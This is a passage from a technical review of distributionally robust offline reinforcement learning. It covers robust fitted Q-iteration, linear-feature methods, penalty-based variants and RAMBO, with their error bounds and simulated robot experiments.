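
In the example, g = 10 and ρ = 0.2, so the bracket is 8 when the robot stays upright, 4 when it stumbles and −2 when it falls. A single target can be negative even though no true value is. The average of the three, weighted by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is 6.2, which is the worst-case value. Least squares fits this average, so it recovers the worst case from ordinary records.

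The full method runs as follows:

1. Choose a class F of candidate Q-functions and a class G of candidates for g, and start with Q₀ = 0.
2. Fit gₖ in G by minimizing the quantile loss, using next-state values from Qₖ.
3. Compute the targets from Qₖ and gₖ, and let Qₖ₊₁ be the function in F with the smallest sum of squared errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then act in each state by taking the action with the highest value under the last Q-function.

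Step 2 is the only new step. The method never estimates the nominal transition probabilities and never constructs a worst-case model.

### Assumptions and the error bound

The guarantee depends on the fail state and three further assumptions:

- **Coverage.** For every policy, the discounted frequency with which it visits a state-action pair on the nominal robot is at most √C times the pair's frequency in the data. This is full concentrability, and the weaker coverage conditions described earlier do not suffice for this proof.
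- **Approximate completeness.** Applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in F gives a function that some member of F matches with mean squared error at most ε_c.
- **Approximate dual realizability.** For every f in F, some g in G comes within ε_dual of the lowest possible quantile loss.

Let J be a policy's worst-case return, averaged over starting states. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap between the best J and that of the learned policy is at most

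γᴷ/(1 − γ)² + √C (√(6ε_c) + γ ε_dual)/(1 − γ)² + 16/(ρ(1 − γ)³) × √(18 C log(2|F||G|/δ)/N)

where |F| and |G| are the numbers of functions in the two classes. The first term comes from stopping after K rounds, the second from the limits of the function classes and the third from the finite dataset.

The last term has three factors of 1/(1 − γ), one because the targets can be as large as a constant times 1/(ρ(1 − γ)), one because errors accumulate over the rounds, and one because acting greedily on a wrong Q-function loses reward at every later step.

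Suppose γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.5, C = 1, the logarithm is 20 and N is one million. The third term is then about 607,000, while no policy can be worth more than 100. Reducing it to 10 would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ records. Even a logarithm of 20 is optimistically small, since with δ = 0.05 it allows about 12 million pairs of functions, far fewer than two neural networks can represent. The second term is also too large to be informative, since a mean squared error of 0.01 in F contributes about 2,400. The first term is the easiest to control and falls below 1 after 1,000 rounds.

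Engineers could not use these numbers to certify a policy, but the theorem shows that robust learning can work with data from the nominal robot alone. The gap goes to zero as the dataset grows if the function classes are rich enough and the data cover every policy on that robot. The error shrinks as 1/√N, as in ordinary fitted Q-iteration.

Panaganti and colleagues state a sample size proportional to 1/((ρε)²(1 − γ)⁴) for a gap of ε/(1 − γ), so ε measures the loss as a share of the largest possible return. For a fixed absolute gap, the sample size grows with the sixth power of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The near-optimal rate of Shi and colleagues for small problems grows only as 1/(ρ(1 − γ)²) at this radius. The two results rest on different assumptions about the data, but much of the 607,000 probably reflects the proof technique rather than the difficulty of the task.

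The factor 1/ρ implies that the smallest radii need the most data, although at ρ = 0 the problem is the ordinary, non-robust one. The factor appears because the analysis allows g to be as large as 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), which is 400 in this example, while the best η never exceeds the largest value, 100. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* caps the dual variable at the largest possible return.

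### The neural version

For their experiments, Panaganti and colleagues added the fit of g and the changed target to Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), an existing offline method. BCQ trains a generative network to propose actions similar to those in the logs, and a second network adjusts the proposals slightly. BCQ then takes the maximum over next actions only among these candidates. Each candidate's score is 0.75 times the lower of two Q-networks' estimates plus 0.25 times the higher.

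BCQ adds conservatism that the theory lacks, because it rarely proposes actions that never occur in the logs, such as the lunge. The theory needs no such protection because its theorem assumes that the data cover every policy. The neural version also takes one gradient step for g and one for the Q-networks on each of 500,000 batches of 1,000 records, whereas the theoretical algorithm solves both fits completely in every round. The network for g has two layers of 64 units, while each Q-network has layers of 400 and 300 units.

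The baseline, which the paper calls FQI, is the same code without the two additions, so the experiments test the effect of adding the robust target to a method that already handles missing actions.

The data came from three simulated tasks:

- **CartPole**, a cart that balances a pole. A trained policy with 30 percent random actions produced 100,000 records.
- **Hopper**, the one-legged robot. One dataset has a million records from a trained policy, again with 30 percent random actions. Panaganti and colleagues trained that policy with the range of motor commands narrowed from [−1, 1] to [−0.85, 0.85], to make the data more varied. The other dataset is the "medium" log from D4RL, with a million records from a partly trained policy.
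- **Half-Cheetah**, a two-legged runner, with the corresponding D4RL log.

They then changed one physical parameter at a time and measured the return. According to the main text, each curve averages 20 seeded runs, but the appendix captions give 20 episodes. If these are test episodes of a single trained policy, they do not show how much the return varies between training runs. The bands extend half a standard deviation to each side of the curves, which covers only about 38 percent of a normal distribution.

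### Results

| Task and data | Change | Robust fitted Q-iteration | Ordinary method | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, varied data | Foot-joint stiffness of 15, nominal 0 | About 3,200 | About 1,400 | 0.5 |
| Hopper, D4RL | Joint damping changed by 30 percent | 3,000 | About 1,400 | 0.5 |
| Half-Cheetah, D4RL | One parameter changed by more than 50 percent | About 5,500 | 4,300 | 0.3 |
| CartPole | 40 percent chance of a perturbed action | 75 percent higher | Baseline | 0.5 |

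The advantage on Hopper is large. With changed damping, the robust policy earned almost as much reward as on the unchanged robot. TD3, an ordinary online method, did well near the nominal settings but lost more reward as the leg or foot joint became stiffer. On CartPole, the robust policy did about as well as a soft-robust method, which trains online on several models from the uncertainty set and so needs data that an offline learner lacks.

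On the D4RL data, Panaganti and colleagues report ten kinds of change. The robust method did better on six, and the two methods performed about the same on the other four:

| Robot | Robust method better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Gravity, joint damping, joint friction | Range of motor commands, thigh-joint stiffness |
| Half-Cheetah | Front joint stiffness, back joint stiffness, range of back motor commands | Joint damping, joint friction |

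No parameter is reliably easy or hard. Changes to damping and friction separate the methods on Hopper but not on Half-Cheetah. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that the methods tie where the data are not representative of the changed parameter. One comparison on Hopper fits this explanation: changing the range of motor commands separated the methods with the varied data but not with the D4RL data, and the policy that generated the varied data had trained with a narrower range. This is only weak evidence, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

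A grid search tried values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the radius ρ, and the reported results use the best value for each task. The ordinary method has no radius to tune, so the robust method got five attempts per task instead of one. Engineers with only logged data could not repeat this search, because it requires a test environment, and choosing ρ without one is a separate problem.

Only the CartPole test clearly lies inside the uncertainty set, because replacing actions with probability 0.4 requires a radius of at most 0.4. The Hopper and Half-Cheetah simulators are deterministic, so a change in stiffness or damping lies outside the set if it moves the next state at all. The theorem therefore does not explain the gains on those two tasks.

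### The link to a smaller discount factor

A short derivation from the dual suggests another explanation, which Panaganti and colleagues do not discuss. When the fail state has value zero, the opponent moves probability ρ from the most valuable outcomes to the fail state. The worst-case value is therefore (1 − ρ) times the mean of the lowest (1 − ρ) share of outcomes. In the running example, the lowest 0.8 of the probability consists of 0.1 at a value of 0, 0.2 at 6 and 0.5 at 10. Its mean is 7.75, so the worst-case value is 0.8 × 7.75 = 6.2.

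In a deterministic environment, a state and a command lead to a single next state, so every share of the outcomes has the same mean. The worst case is then simply (1 − ρ)V(s′), and if g is exact, the target becomes

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ(1 − ρ) max_b f(s′ᵢ, b)

This is the target of ordinary fitted Q-iteration with discount factor γ(1 − ρ). For γ = 0.99, that discount factor is 0.495 at the radius used for CartPole and Hopper, and 0.693 at the radius used for Half-Cheetah. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 2 with 0.495 and 3.3 with 0.693. The random actions in the logs do not change this, because the logs contain the actions the robot executed.

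Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for an opponent that keeps the nominal model with probability 1 − ε and draws the next state from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. Optimizing against this opponent is equivalent, up to a constant, to using the discount (1 − ε)γ. The set of distributions this opponent can produce is smaller than a total variation ball of radius ε, because the opponent has to take probability from good and bad outcomes alike. With ε = 0.2, the worst case in the running example is 0.8 × 8.2 = 6.56, compared with 6.2 for total variation. The two sets give the same worst case when the next state is certain under the nominal model.

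Shortening the horizon to make a policy robust can lead it to choose riskier actions. Suppose a robot can either walk safely for a reward of 1 per step or sprint for 1.2 per step and fall permanently after three steps. At a discount of 0.99, walking is worth 100 and sprinting about 3.6. At 0.495, walking is worth 1.98 and sprinting 2.09, so the robust policy sprints. Sprinting is optimal for the robust problem because the worst model in a ball of radius 0.5 makes the robot fall with probability one half at every step, whatever it does. It would be a poor choice for a real robot with slightly stiff joints.

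The policies in the experiments did not behave this way, since the Hopper policy scored around 3,000. This may be because BCQ chooses only among actions that resemble those in the logs, and the logs come from policies that could already hop. Even a Q-function that accounts for rewards only a few steps ahead can then pick good actions.

A smaller discount can also improve offline learning even when the dynamics do not change. Hu and colleagues bound the loss of one conservative method by an estimation error that grows as 1/(1 − γ)² and a bias from planning with the wrong discount. Going from 0.99 to 0.495 makes 1/(1 − γ)² about 2,550 times smaller. Their bound on the bias is then 98 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing, but they note that this bound is usually very loose in practice. They also find that the discount strongly affects offline results on D4RL tasks. Some of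 the advantage on Hopper could therefore come from smaller estimation errors.

The neural version is not exactly ordinary learning with a shorter horizon, because its g is not exact. For ρ = 0.5, the target simplifies for any g to

yᵢ = rᵢ + (γ/2) [ V(s′ᵢ) − |g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − V(s′ᵢ)| ]

Besides halving the discount, the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the error of g. The penalty is largest where the small network predicts the next state's value badly, perhaps because records are scarce there or because the value changes abruptly, as it does near a fall. The penalty could make the policy more robust by steering it away from such places. Panaganti and colleagues do not report how large the error of g is.

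One could separate these explanations by training the ordinary method on the same data with discounts of 0.495 and 0.693, then repeating the tests. In the published comparison, both methods used a discount of 0.99. If the ordinary method with the lower discounts matched the robust method, the gains would not require a learned g. If it fell short, the penalty from g would be the likely cause of the remaining gap.

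Half-Cheetah poses a further difficulty because it has no obvious fail state. CartPole and Hopper end a run when the pole or the robot falls, which is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever. A run of the standard Half-Cheetah task continues for 1,000 steps even if the robot lands on its back, where it can still move and collect reward. Its rewards can also be negative, because they are forward speed minus a penalty for using the motors. The lowest value V_min is therefore not known to be zero, and the theorem does not apply.

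The practical harm may be small. Using the true V_min would add γρV_min to every target. In a task that never ends early, this shifts all Q-values by the same amount and leaves the action ranking unchanged. The estimated values would no longer be reliable lower bounds, but the policy would be the same if both functions fit exactly. The gain on Half-Cheetah therefore cannot come from avoiding a fail state, so the shorter horizon and the penalty from g are more plausible causes.

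### Other divergences and additional online data

Panaganti and colleagues limited their method to total variation and named other divergences as future work. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, extend it to a class that includes KL and chi-square. They replace the radius by a price λ that the opponent pays per unit of divergence D from the nominal distribution p₀:

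(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p of { Σ p(s′) V(s′) + λ D(p, p₀) }

A high price keeps the opponent close to the nominal model, so a large λ corresponds to a small ρ. The dual again needs only nominal data:

max over η of { η − λ E[φ*((η − V(s′))/λ)] }

where φ* is a function determined by the divergence. The offline algorithm keeps the same loop, with one fit for g and one for the Q-function, and changes only the loss and the target.

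The error bound has the same form as before, with a constant that depends on the divergence and on λ in place of 1/ρ. The coverage assumption is generally stronger, because the data must cover every policy under every model within a certain divergence of the nominal one, not only under the nominal model. The exception is total variation with a fail state, where coverage under the nominal model is enough.

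The second algorithm in the paper, HyTQ, relaxes the coverage assumption by letting the learner collect more data on the nominal robot. It works with total variation and tasks of H steps. In each round, the learner runs the current greedy policy on the robot and adds one record for each step of the task. It then refits g and Q on the original log and all the new records, working backward from the last step. The new records correct the values of overrated actions such as the lunge, so the original log only has to cover the states and actions that the best robust policy visits on the nominal robot.

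The formulas for HyTQ can be simplified further than they are in the paper. Its loss for g is the average of (g − V(s′))₊ − g, which equals minus the smaller of g and V(s′). A larger g never increases this loss, so the constant g = λ, the largest value allowed, is always optimal. The target is then the reward plus the smaller of V(s′) and λ, so HyTQ is fitted Q-iteration with next-state values capped at λ and does not need to learn g. With λ = 6, the running example gives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The opponent turns every upright outcome into a fall, because doing so lowers the value by 10 and carries a penalty of 6, but it does not change the stumbles.

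Such a policy assigns the same value to all next states worth more than λ. If λ is at least as large as the highest possible return, the cap has no effect and the policy is the ordinary one. In a deterministic simulator, a fixed λ thus caps future values, while a fixed radius shrinks them all by the same proportion.

The paper has no experiments section, so its advantages over the 2022 method are theoretical so far. HyTQ also requires engineers to run unfinished policies on the nominal robot, which takes it out of the offline setting, but it still needs no data from the changed robot.

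## Training with linear models and with penalties on the worst case

Robust fitted Q-iteration has to learn a function g because every state-action pair has its own worst case. If the transition model is linear in d known features, d worst cases per time step are enough, regardless of the number of states. The methods below mostly address undiscounted tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

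### Linear models and the d-rectangular set

In the linear Markov decision processes used here, the next-state distribution is a weighted average of d factor distributions:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′)

The weights φᵢ(s, a) are known features that are nonnegative and sum to one. The factor distributions μᵢ are unknown. The reward is linear in the same features, r(s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) θᵢ.

Suppose the robot at the gap can choose any command between the short step and the long stride. A command with weight w on the stride has the stride's outcomes with probability w and the step's outcomes otherwise. As before, the stride succeeds with probability 0.8 and the step always succeeds. A successful stride is worth 10, a step is worth 7, and a fall is worth 0.

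With a d-rectangular uncertainty set, the opponent picks a worst distribution for each feature, within radius ρ of μᵢ. That distribution is the worst for every state-action pair that uses the feature. At a total variation radius of 0.2, the worst case is 5.6 for the step and 6 for the stride, and the worst case for any other command is the weighted average of the two. An (s,a)-rectangular ball of the same radius instead lets the opponent change each state-action pair's mixture directly.

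| Weight on the stride | Nominal value | Worst case, (s,a)-rectangular | Worst case, d-rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.25 | 5.25 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

For the halfway command, the first opponent takes its full 0.2 of probability from the outcome worth 10. The d-rectangular opponent can take only 0.1 from the stride's outcomes and must take the other 0.1 from the step's outcomes, so it does less harm.

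The d-rectangular values also lie on a straight line, while the (s,a)-rectangular ones fall and then rise. In general, the robust Q-function is

Q(s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) (θᵢ + wᵢ), where wᵢ = min over μ within ρ of μᵢ of E_μ[V(s′)]

so a learner only has to estimate d numbers wᵢ at each time step.

*Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2022) shows that computing (s,a)-rectangular worst cases first and then fitting a line to them can rank actions in the wrong order. In its one-step example, action 0 has an average reward of 1, action 1 has an average of 0, and the actions between them mix the two reward distributions. Action 0 has the higher worst-case value, but the fitted line ranks action 1 above it.

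The d-rectangular set is less pessimistic because it contains fewer models. For example, it leaves out a fault that affects only medium strides. But it can still combine a bad step with a bad stride even when no single fault would produce both. Wang and colleagues point out that it becomes the ordinary (s,a)-rectangular set when there is one feature per state-action pair.

### Robust pessimistic value iteration

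Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for total variation sets. It starts at the last time step, after which all values are zero, and works backward:

1. For a trial cap α, replace each recorded next-state value V(s′) by the smaller of V(s′) and α. Fit these capped values to the features by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient zᵢ(α) estimates the average capped value under μᵢ.
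2. For each feature, find the cap that maximizes zᵢ(α) − ρ(α − V_min). The maximum is the estimate of wᵢ.
3. Compute Σ φᵢ(s, a)(θᵢ + wᵢ), subtract an uncertainty term, and clip the result to the range of possible returns.
4. In each state, take the action with the highest result. Use its value as V for the preceding time step and repeat.

Step 2 uses the same dual formula as robust fitted Q-iteration, but with one cap per feature instead of one per state-action pair. Step 1 is necessary because nobody observes draws from μᵢ. Suppose the logs contain only short steps, worth 7 on average, and halfway commands, worth 7.5. The regression estimates that the stride is worth 8, although the logs contain no strides. An error of 0.1 in the halfway command's average becomes an error of 0.2 in the stride's estimate.

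The uncertainty term is

b Σ φᵢ(s, a) √((Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

where b is a constant and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records at that time step, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Ordinary linear methods subtract b√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is never larger for the same b. The robust term has to be larger because each feature uses its own cap, so errors in different features need not cancel.

For example, suppose the log contains only 100 halfway commands and the multiple of the identity is 1. The ordinary term for the halfway command is 0.10b, but the robust term is 0.71b. The robust term is larger because the robust value depends on how much of the command's average value comes from the step and how much from the stride. The records determine the average well but give no information about that split. If the log instead contained 50 pure steps and 50 pure strides, the robust term would be 0.14b.

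### The KL version and its assumption

Ma and colleagues gave the first methods of this kind, for KL sets. The dual of a KL set contains a logarithm, so their learner regresses exp(−V(s′)/β) on the features, takes the logarithm of each coefficient, and searches over β. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies online learning, states that the logarithm can amplify regression errors exponentially in H. With V = 20 and β = 2, the exponential is about 0.000045. Overestimating it by 0.0001 lowers the estimated value from 20 to 17.7, while underestimating it by the same amount makes it negative, so its logarithm is undefined.

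Ridge regression makes this worse because it pulls coefficients toward zero, where the logarithm is infinite. Ma and colleagues therefore fit exp(−V/β) − 1 and add the 1 back before taking the logarithm. A feature with little data then gets a value near zero instead of near infinity.

Their guarantee assumes a known positive lower bound on the best β for every feature. The short step violates this assumption because its next state is always worth 7, so the best β is zero at any positive radius. Blanchet and colleagues state a similar assumption for every distribution over states, which cannot hold if taken literally, since some of those distributions put all probability on one state. Liu and Xu also report technical flaws in Ma and colleagues' proofs, so the rates from that paper should be treated with some caution.

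### Rates and the lower bound

The table gives the order of the loss in worst-case return after n recorded runs, omitting logarithms and constants, including coverage constants. The entry for Ma and colleagues assumes that β is small.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Features the data must cover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, basic | KL | All | √(dβ) H^1.5 exp(H/β) / √n |
| Ma and colleagues, pessimistic | KL | Those the best policy visits | d^1.5 √β H^1.5 exp(H/β) / √n |
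| Liu and Xu, basic | Total variation | All | d H² / √n |
| Liu and Xu, variance-weighted | Total variation | All | d H min{1/ρ, H} / √n |
| Wang and colleagues, basic | Total variation | Those the best robust policy visits under any model in the set | d H² / √n |

The powers of d are not directly comparable. "All" means that κ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, is positive. Ma and colleagues treat κ as a constant, but it can't exceed 1/d for features that sum to one. Liu and Xu's basic bound, √d H²/√(κn), has the same √d but becomes dH²/√n when κ is proportional to 1/d.

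Variance weighting changes step 1. The learner uses separate data to estimate how much the next-state value varies for each record, then gives noisier records less weight. This helps in robust problems because their values span a smaller range, at most about min{1/ρ, H}, as explained earlier for small problems. With H = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the range is about 5 instead of 20, so the bound falls by a factor of four and reaching the same accuracy takes a sixteenth of the data.

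Liu and Xu prove that no method can improve on their variance-weighted bound by more than a factor of order √d, where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithms. With 100 features, that is a factor of about ten in the loss, or about 100 in the amount of data. Their lower bound grows when the data cover the features poorly under some model in the set.

These guarantees apply only to very large datasets. The basic method's theorem requires more than 20,449 d²H²/κ runs. With ten features (d = 10), 20 steps (H = 20) and the best possible κ of 0.1, that is about 8 billion runs.

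Wang and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same estimates and uncertainty term. Their analysis does not need κ to be positive. They split the runs so that the regression at one time step does not reuse data that went into the value estimates for later steps. Their basic method needs about C d²H⁴/ε² runs for a loss of ε, where C measures coverage. This is fewer than Blanchet and colleagues' bound by at least a factor of d. Their variance-weighted version, however, requires full coverage, and its theorem also assumes √d ≥ H, which means at least 400 features for a task of 20 steps. The paper is purely theoretical.

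### Replacing the radius by a penalty

Cheng Tang, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, charge the opponent a price λ per unit of divergence, as Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar do, but for each feature instead of each state-action pair:

wᵢ = min over μ of { E_μ[V(s′)] + λ D(μ, μᵢ) }

The Q-function therefore stays linear. The method, called R2PVI, follows the four steps above with a simpler step 2.

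The table applies the penalty to the earlier command, which leaves the robot upright, stumbling or fallen with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These states have values 10, 6 and 0. Each λ is the penalty weight at which the worst distribution within the given radius is also a worst distribution under the penalty.

| Distance | Penalized worst case | λ | Its value | Worst case with the matching radius |
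|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | E[min(V, V_min + λ)] | 10 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| KL | −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] | 6.9 | 7.28 | 6.17 |
| Chi-square | max over α of { E[min(V, α)] − Var(min(V, α))/(4λ) } | 2.33 | 7.13 | 6.07 |

Total variation needs only one regression per time step because every feature has the same cap. KL also needs one regression, followed by a logarithm. Chi-square still requires a search over α for each feature.

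The penalized values are higher because they include the penalty on the opponent's changes to the model, so they are not lower bounds on the return. But for any linear model, however far from the nominal one, the policy's return is at least its penalized value minus λ times the expected total divergence along the run. If λ = 6 and a fault adds a divergence of 0.05 at each of 20 steps, the total divergence is 1, so the return is at most 6 below the penalized value. A radius instead gives one bound for all models inside the set and none for models outside it.

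The KL version of R2PVI can overestimate the value of actions that use features missing from the data. The regression coefficient of such a feature is zero, which R2PVI raises to exp(−H/λ) to keep the logarithm finite. This corresponds to a value of H, the highest possible. If b is set as the theorem prescribes, the uncertainty penalty exceeds H and cancels the error. But one of the experiments used b = 0.1, which would lower the value of an action that uses only the missing feature by just 0.1. Engineers who use this version with a small b can catch this problem by first checking that every feature occurs in the data.

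### The guarantee

Up to logarithmic factors and a coverage constant, R2PVI's loss is of order d²H²/√n for total variation, d²H^1.5 √λ exp(H/λ)/√n for KL, and d²H²(1 + H/λ)/√n for chi-square. The KL bound no longer requires an assumption about β, because engineers choose λ, but it still grows exponentially in H/λ as λ shrinks.

The coverage condition applies to every model whose factor distributions diverge from the nominal ones by at most V_max/λ, where V_max is the largest value at the next step. For total variation, this bound excludes no models when the penalty has an effect, because λ is then below V_max and V_max/λ is above 1, the largest possible total variation distance. The data must therefore cover the features that the best robust policy uses under every linear model.

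Tang and colleagues also prove a lower bound and describe R2PVI as near-optimal up to a factor that depends on the divergence. That factor is of order dH for total variation and includes exp(H/λ) for KL, so the gap between R2PVI's guarantee and the lower bound can be large.

### When a penalty and a radius disagree

Tang and colleagues compare λ to 1/ρ, but the exact relation depends on the divergence and on the values. For chi-square, as long as no probability reaches zero, the matching price is

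λ = (standard deviation of V) / (2√ρ)

A fixed λ corresponds to a larger radius for features whose outcomes vary more in value. If one feature's standard deviation is ten times another's, its effective radius is 100 times as large.

Choosing a fixed penalty instead of a fixed radius can change the policy. Suppose a long stride yields 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. A cautious step yields 7.8 or 5.8 with equal probability, for a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 1. At a chi-square radius of 0.25, the worst-case means are 6 for the stride and 6.3 for the step, so the robust policy takes the step. The matching penalty coefficient for the stride is λ = 4. With that coefficient for both actions, the penalized values are 7 for the stride and 6.74 for the step, so the policy takes the stride.

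Any λ below 3.125 would restore the step in this example. But in a task with many states, a λ that reproduces the radius policy in one state may not do so in another.

With total variation, the penalty is all-or-nothing. In the table's example, the opponent turns every upright outcome into a fall if λ is below 10 and none of them if λ is above 10. With a radius of 0.2, the opponent always moves exactly 0.2 of the probability. A radius is better for engineers who know the largest plausible change, while the penalty suits those who can say how much they fear a change relative to its size.

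### Experiments on two small problems

The first test problem has 16 actions, three steps and five states, including a fail state and a goal. The log contains 100 runs with random actions. Tang and colleagues changed the transition probabilities at the first step and compared R2PVI with an ordinary pessimistic linear method. R2PVI earned more reward than the ordinary method under large changes but less under small ones. Its average reward covered about the same range as that of Liu and Xu's method across different settings of λ and ρ.

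The second problem is an American put option, which pays 100 minus the price if its holder exercises it while the price is below 100. The price rises or falls by 2 percent at each of 20 steps, and a rise has probability 0.5 in the data. The features are overlapping triangular functions of the price. This problem does not exactly fit the linear model, so it also tests the methods under a mild mismatch.

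Ma and colleagues trained on 1,000 runs with KL radii from 0.01 to 0.10 and tested the policies on problems where the chance of a rise ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These radii are sensible, since raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 and raising it to 0.7 gives 0.08. The robust policies earned more than the ordinary one when the chance was above 0.55. With a radius of 0.01, the robust policy did about as well as the ordinary one on the nominal problem. When there were few training runs, using fewer features gave more accurate value estimates despite the cruder approximation.

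On the same problem, R2PVI matched the return of Liu and Xu's method for suitable λ and ρ. R2PVI took about as long to run as the ordinary method, while the two radius-based methods took longer because they search for a cap or a β for every feature. Those two methods are still fast compared with solving each state-action pair separately. With 61 features and 1,000 runs, Ma and colleagues' method finished in under 10 seconds, while an earlier method that solves each pair separately took over 1,000 seconds.

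### Linear mixture sets and recent work

In *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Xu (2025) assume that the engineers know d complete transition models, such as simulators with different joint stiffness, but not the weights that combine them into the real robot's dynamics. The uncertainty set limits how far these weights can move.

In the original gap example, suppose one simulator has loose joints and the other has stiff ones, with all the nominal weight on the loose one. If the opponent can move the weight freely, the robust policy takes the short step, whereas with the uniform ball it took the stride. The mixture set avoids this error because it lets each action's dynamics change only as much as the simulators differ. But it also lets the opponent choose new weights at every state-action pair, so the opponent can still combine a stiff knee in one state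 with a loose one in another.

For total variation, the loss is of order dH²/√n times a coverage constant. The method with this guarantee applies double pessimism and cannot be computed in practice. Liu and Xu tested two computable approximations, which were more robust to changed dynamics than ordinary methods.

Much of the other recent work lets the learner collect data on the nominal robot. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2026) reach an average loss of order dH min{1/ρ, H}/√n after n runs, the same rate as the variance-weighted offline method. Their learner changes its policy rarely, so the number of searches for a cap grows with log n instead of n. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends d-rectangular sets to several players. *Policy Regularized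 Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) adds a penalty on the policy, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) recovers the linear model as a special case of a broader theory.

### Limits for neural networks

All the guarantees above assume features that are known and fixed before training. A neural network learns its features from the same data, and they change as its value estimates change, so the matrix Λ no longer measures how much evidence supports an estimate in the way the proofs require.

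Good fixed features are hard to construct for a robot. The option example needs a grid over only one price, but a grid with ten points for each of 17 state coordinates would have 10¹⁷ features. The model also treats a halfway command as a random mix of two outcomes. In the gap example, it predicts a short step half the time and a long stride the other half, whereas a real medium stride lands in between. Adding features for intermediate strides helps, but it increases d and so requires more data.

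If the absolute differences between the true next-state probabilities and those of the best linear model sum to at most ξ, Ma and colleagues' bound gains a term H(H − 1)ξ/2, where H is the number of steps. More data does not remove this term. With 100 steps and ξ = 0.02, it is 99, while the largest possible return is 100. The option results suggest that performance can be much better than such bounds, but those results come from a problem with one price and two actions.

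The penalized formulas do not require linear features. A neural method can also cap its next-state values or average exp(−V/λ), but it would need separate evidence that the resulting policy is robust.

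## Training with learned dynamics models and deep actor-critic methods

Neural methods can avoid fixed features by learning a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. RAMBO lets an adversary alter this model to guard against missing data. DR-SAC and DROCO address changed dynamics, using learned models to estimate a worst case.

### RAMBO

A dynamics model fitted to the logs is unreliable where records are scarce, and a policy trained inside it learns to exploit its errors. If the model happens to predict that a lunge from a crouch ends upright, the policy will lunge. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the model pessimistic in such places by treating training as a game:

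max over π of min over P in 𝒫_D of V^π(P)

Here 𝒫_D is essentially the confidence region used in double pessimism, the set of models that stay close to the best fit on the logged pairs. The logs contain no lunge from a crouch, for example, so the adversary may choose any outcome for it. RAMBO has no second uncertainty set for changed dynamics.

Nobody knows how to search this set exactly with neural networks, so RAMBO alternates small updates:

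1. Fit several networks to the logs by maximum likelihood. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Simulate the current policy for a few steps, starting from logged states.
3. Update the policy and its value estimates on a mixture of logged and simulated transitions.
4. Change the model slightly to reduce λV^π(P) minus the average log-likelihood of the logs, then return to step 2.

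Step 3 uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor is a policy trained to choose actions with high estimated Q-values. SAC also rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its choices.

Step 4 needs to know how a change in the model affects the policy's return. The gradient is

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) ∇ log P(s′, r | s, a)]

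The first factor compares the value of one simulated outcome with the average value for the same action. The earlier command leaves the robot upright, stumbling or fallen, with values of 10, 6 and 0 and an average of 8.2. Staying upright is 1.8 better than average, stumbling is 2.2 worse and falling is 8.2 worse. A step against the gradient therefore makes the upright outcome less likely and the other two more likely.

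The log-likelihood term opposes this change wherever the dataset has records. The balance depends on λ, which was 0.0003 in the experiments whenever the adversary was active. Suppose the logs show that a long stride succeeds with probability 0.8, a success is worth 10, and both terms average over the recorded strides. In a table-based version, the adversary would then lower the success rate only to about 0.7995. Lowering it to 0.5, the rate on the stiff robot, would require a λ of 0.12, which is 400 times larger. RAMBO therefore gives almost no protection against stiff joints in well-recorded situations. Rigter and colleagues did not design it for this, since they assume that the dataset comes from the true environment.

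RAMBO's main experiments test each policy in the environment that produced its data. On a scale where an expert scores 100, RAMBO averaged 68.9 across 12 D4RL datasets from three simulated robots, compared with 64.4 for the best earlier method. Without adversarial updates, RAMBO's average fell to 57.9.

These results depend partly on tuning. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings per dataset, one of which turned the adversary off, and reported the best result. When they instead chose the setting based on the size and stability of the Q-values during training, which needs no test environment, the average score was 65.5. This is only about one point above the best earlier method, with a standard deviation of about three points across training runs.

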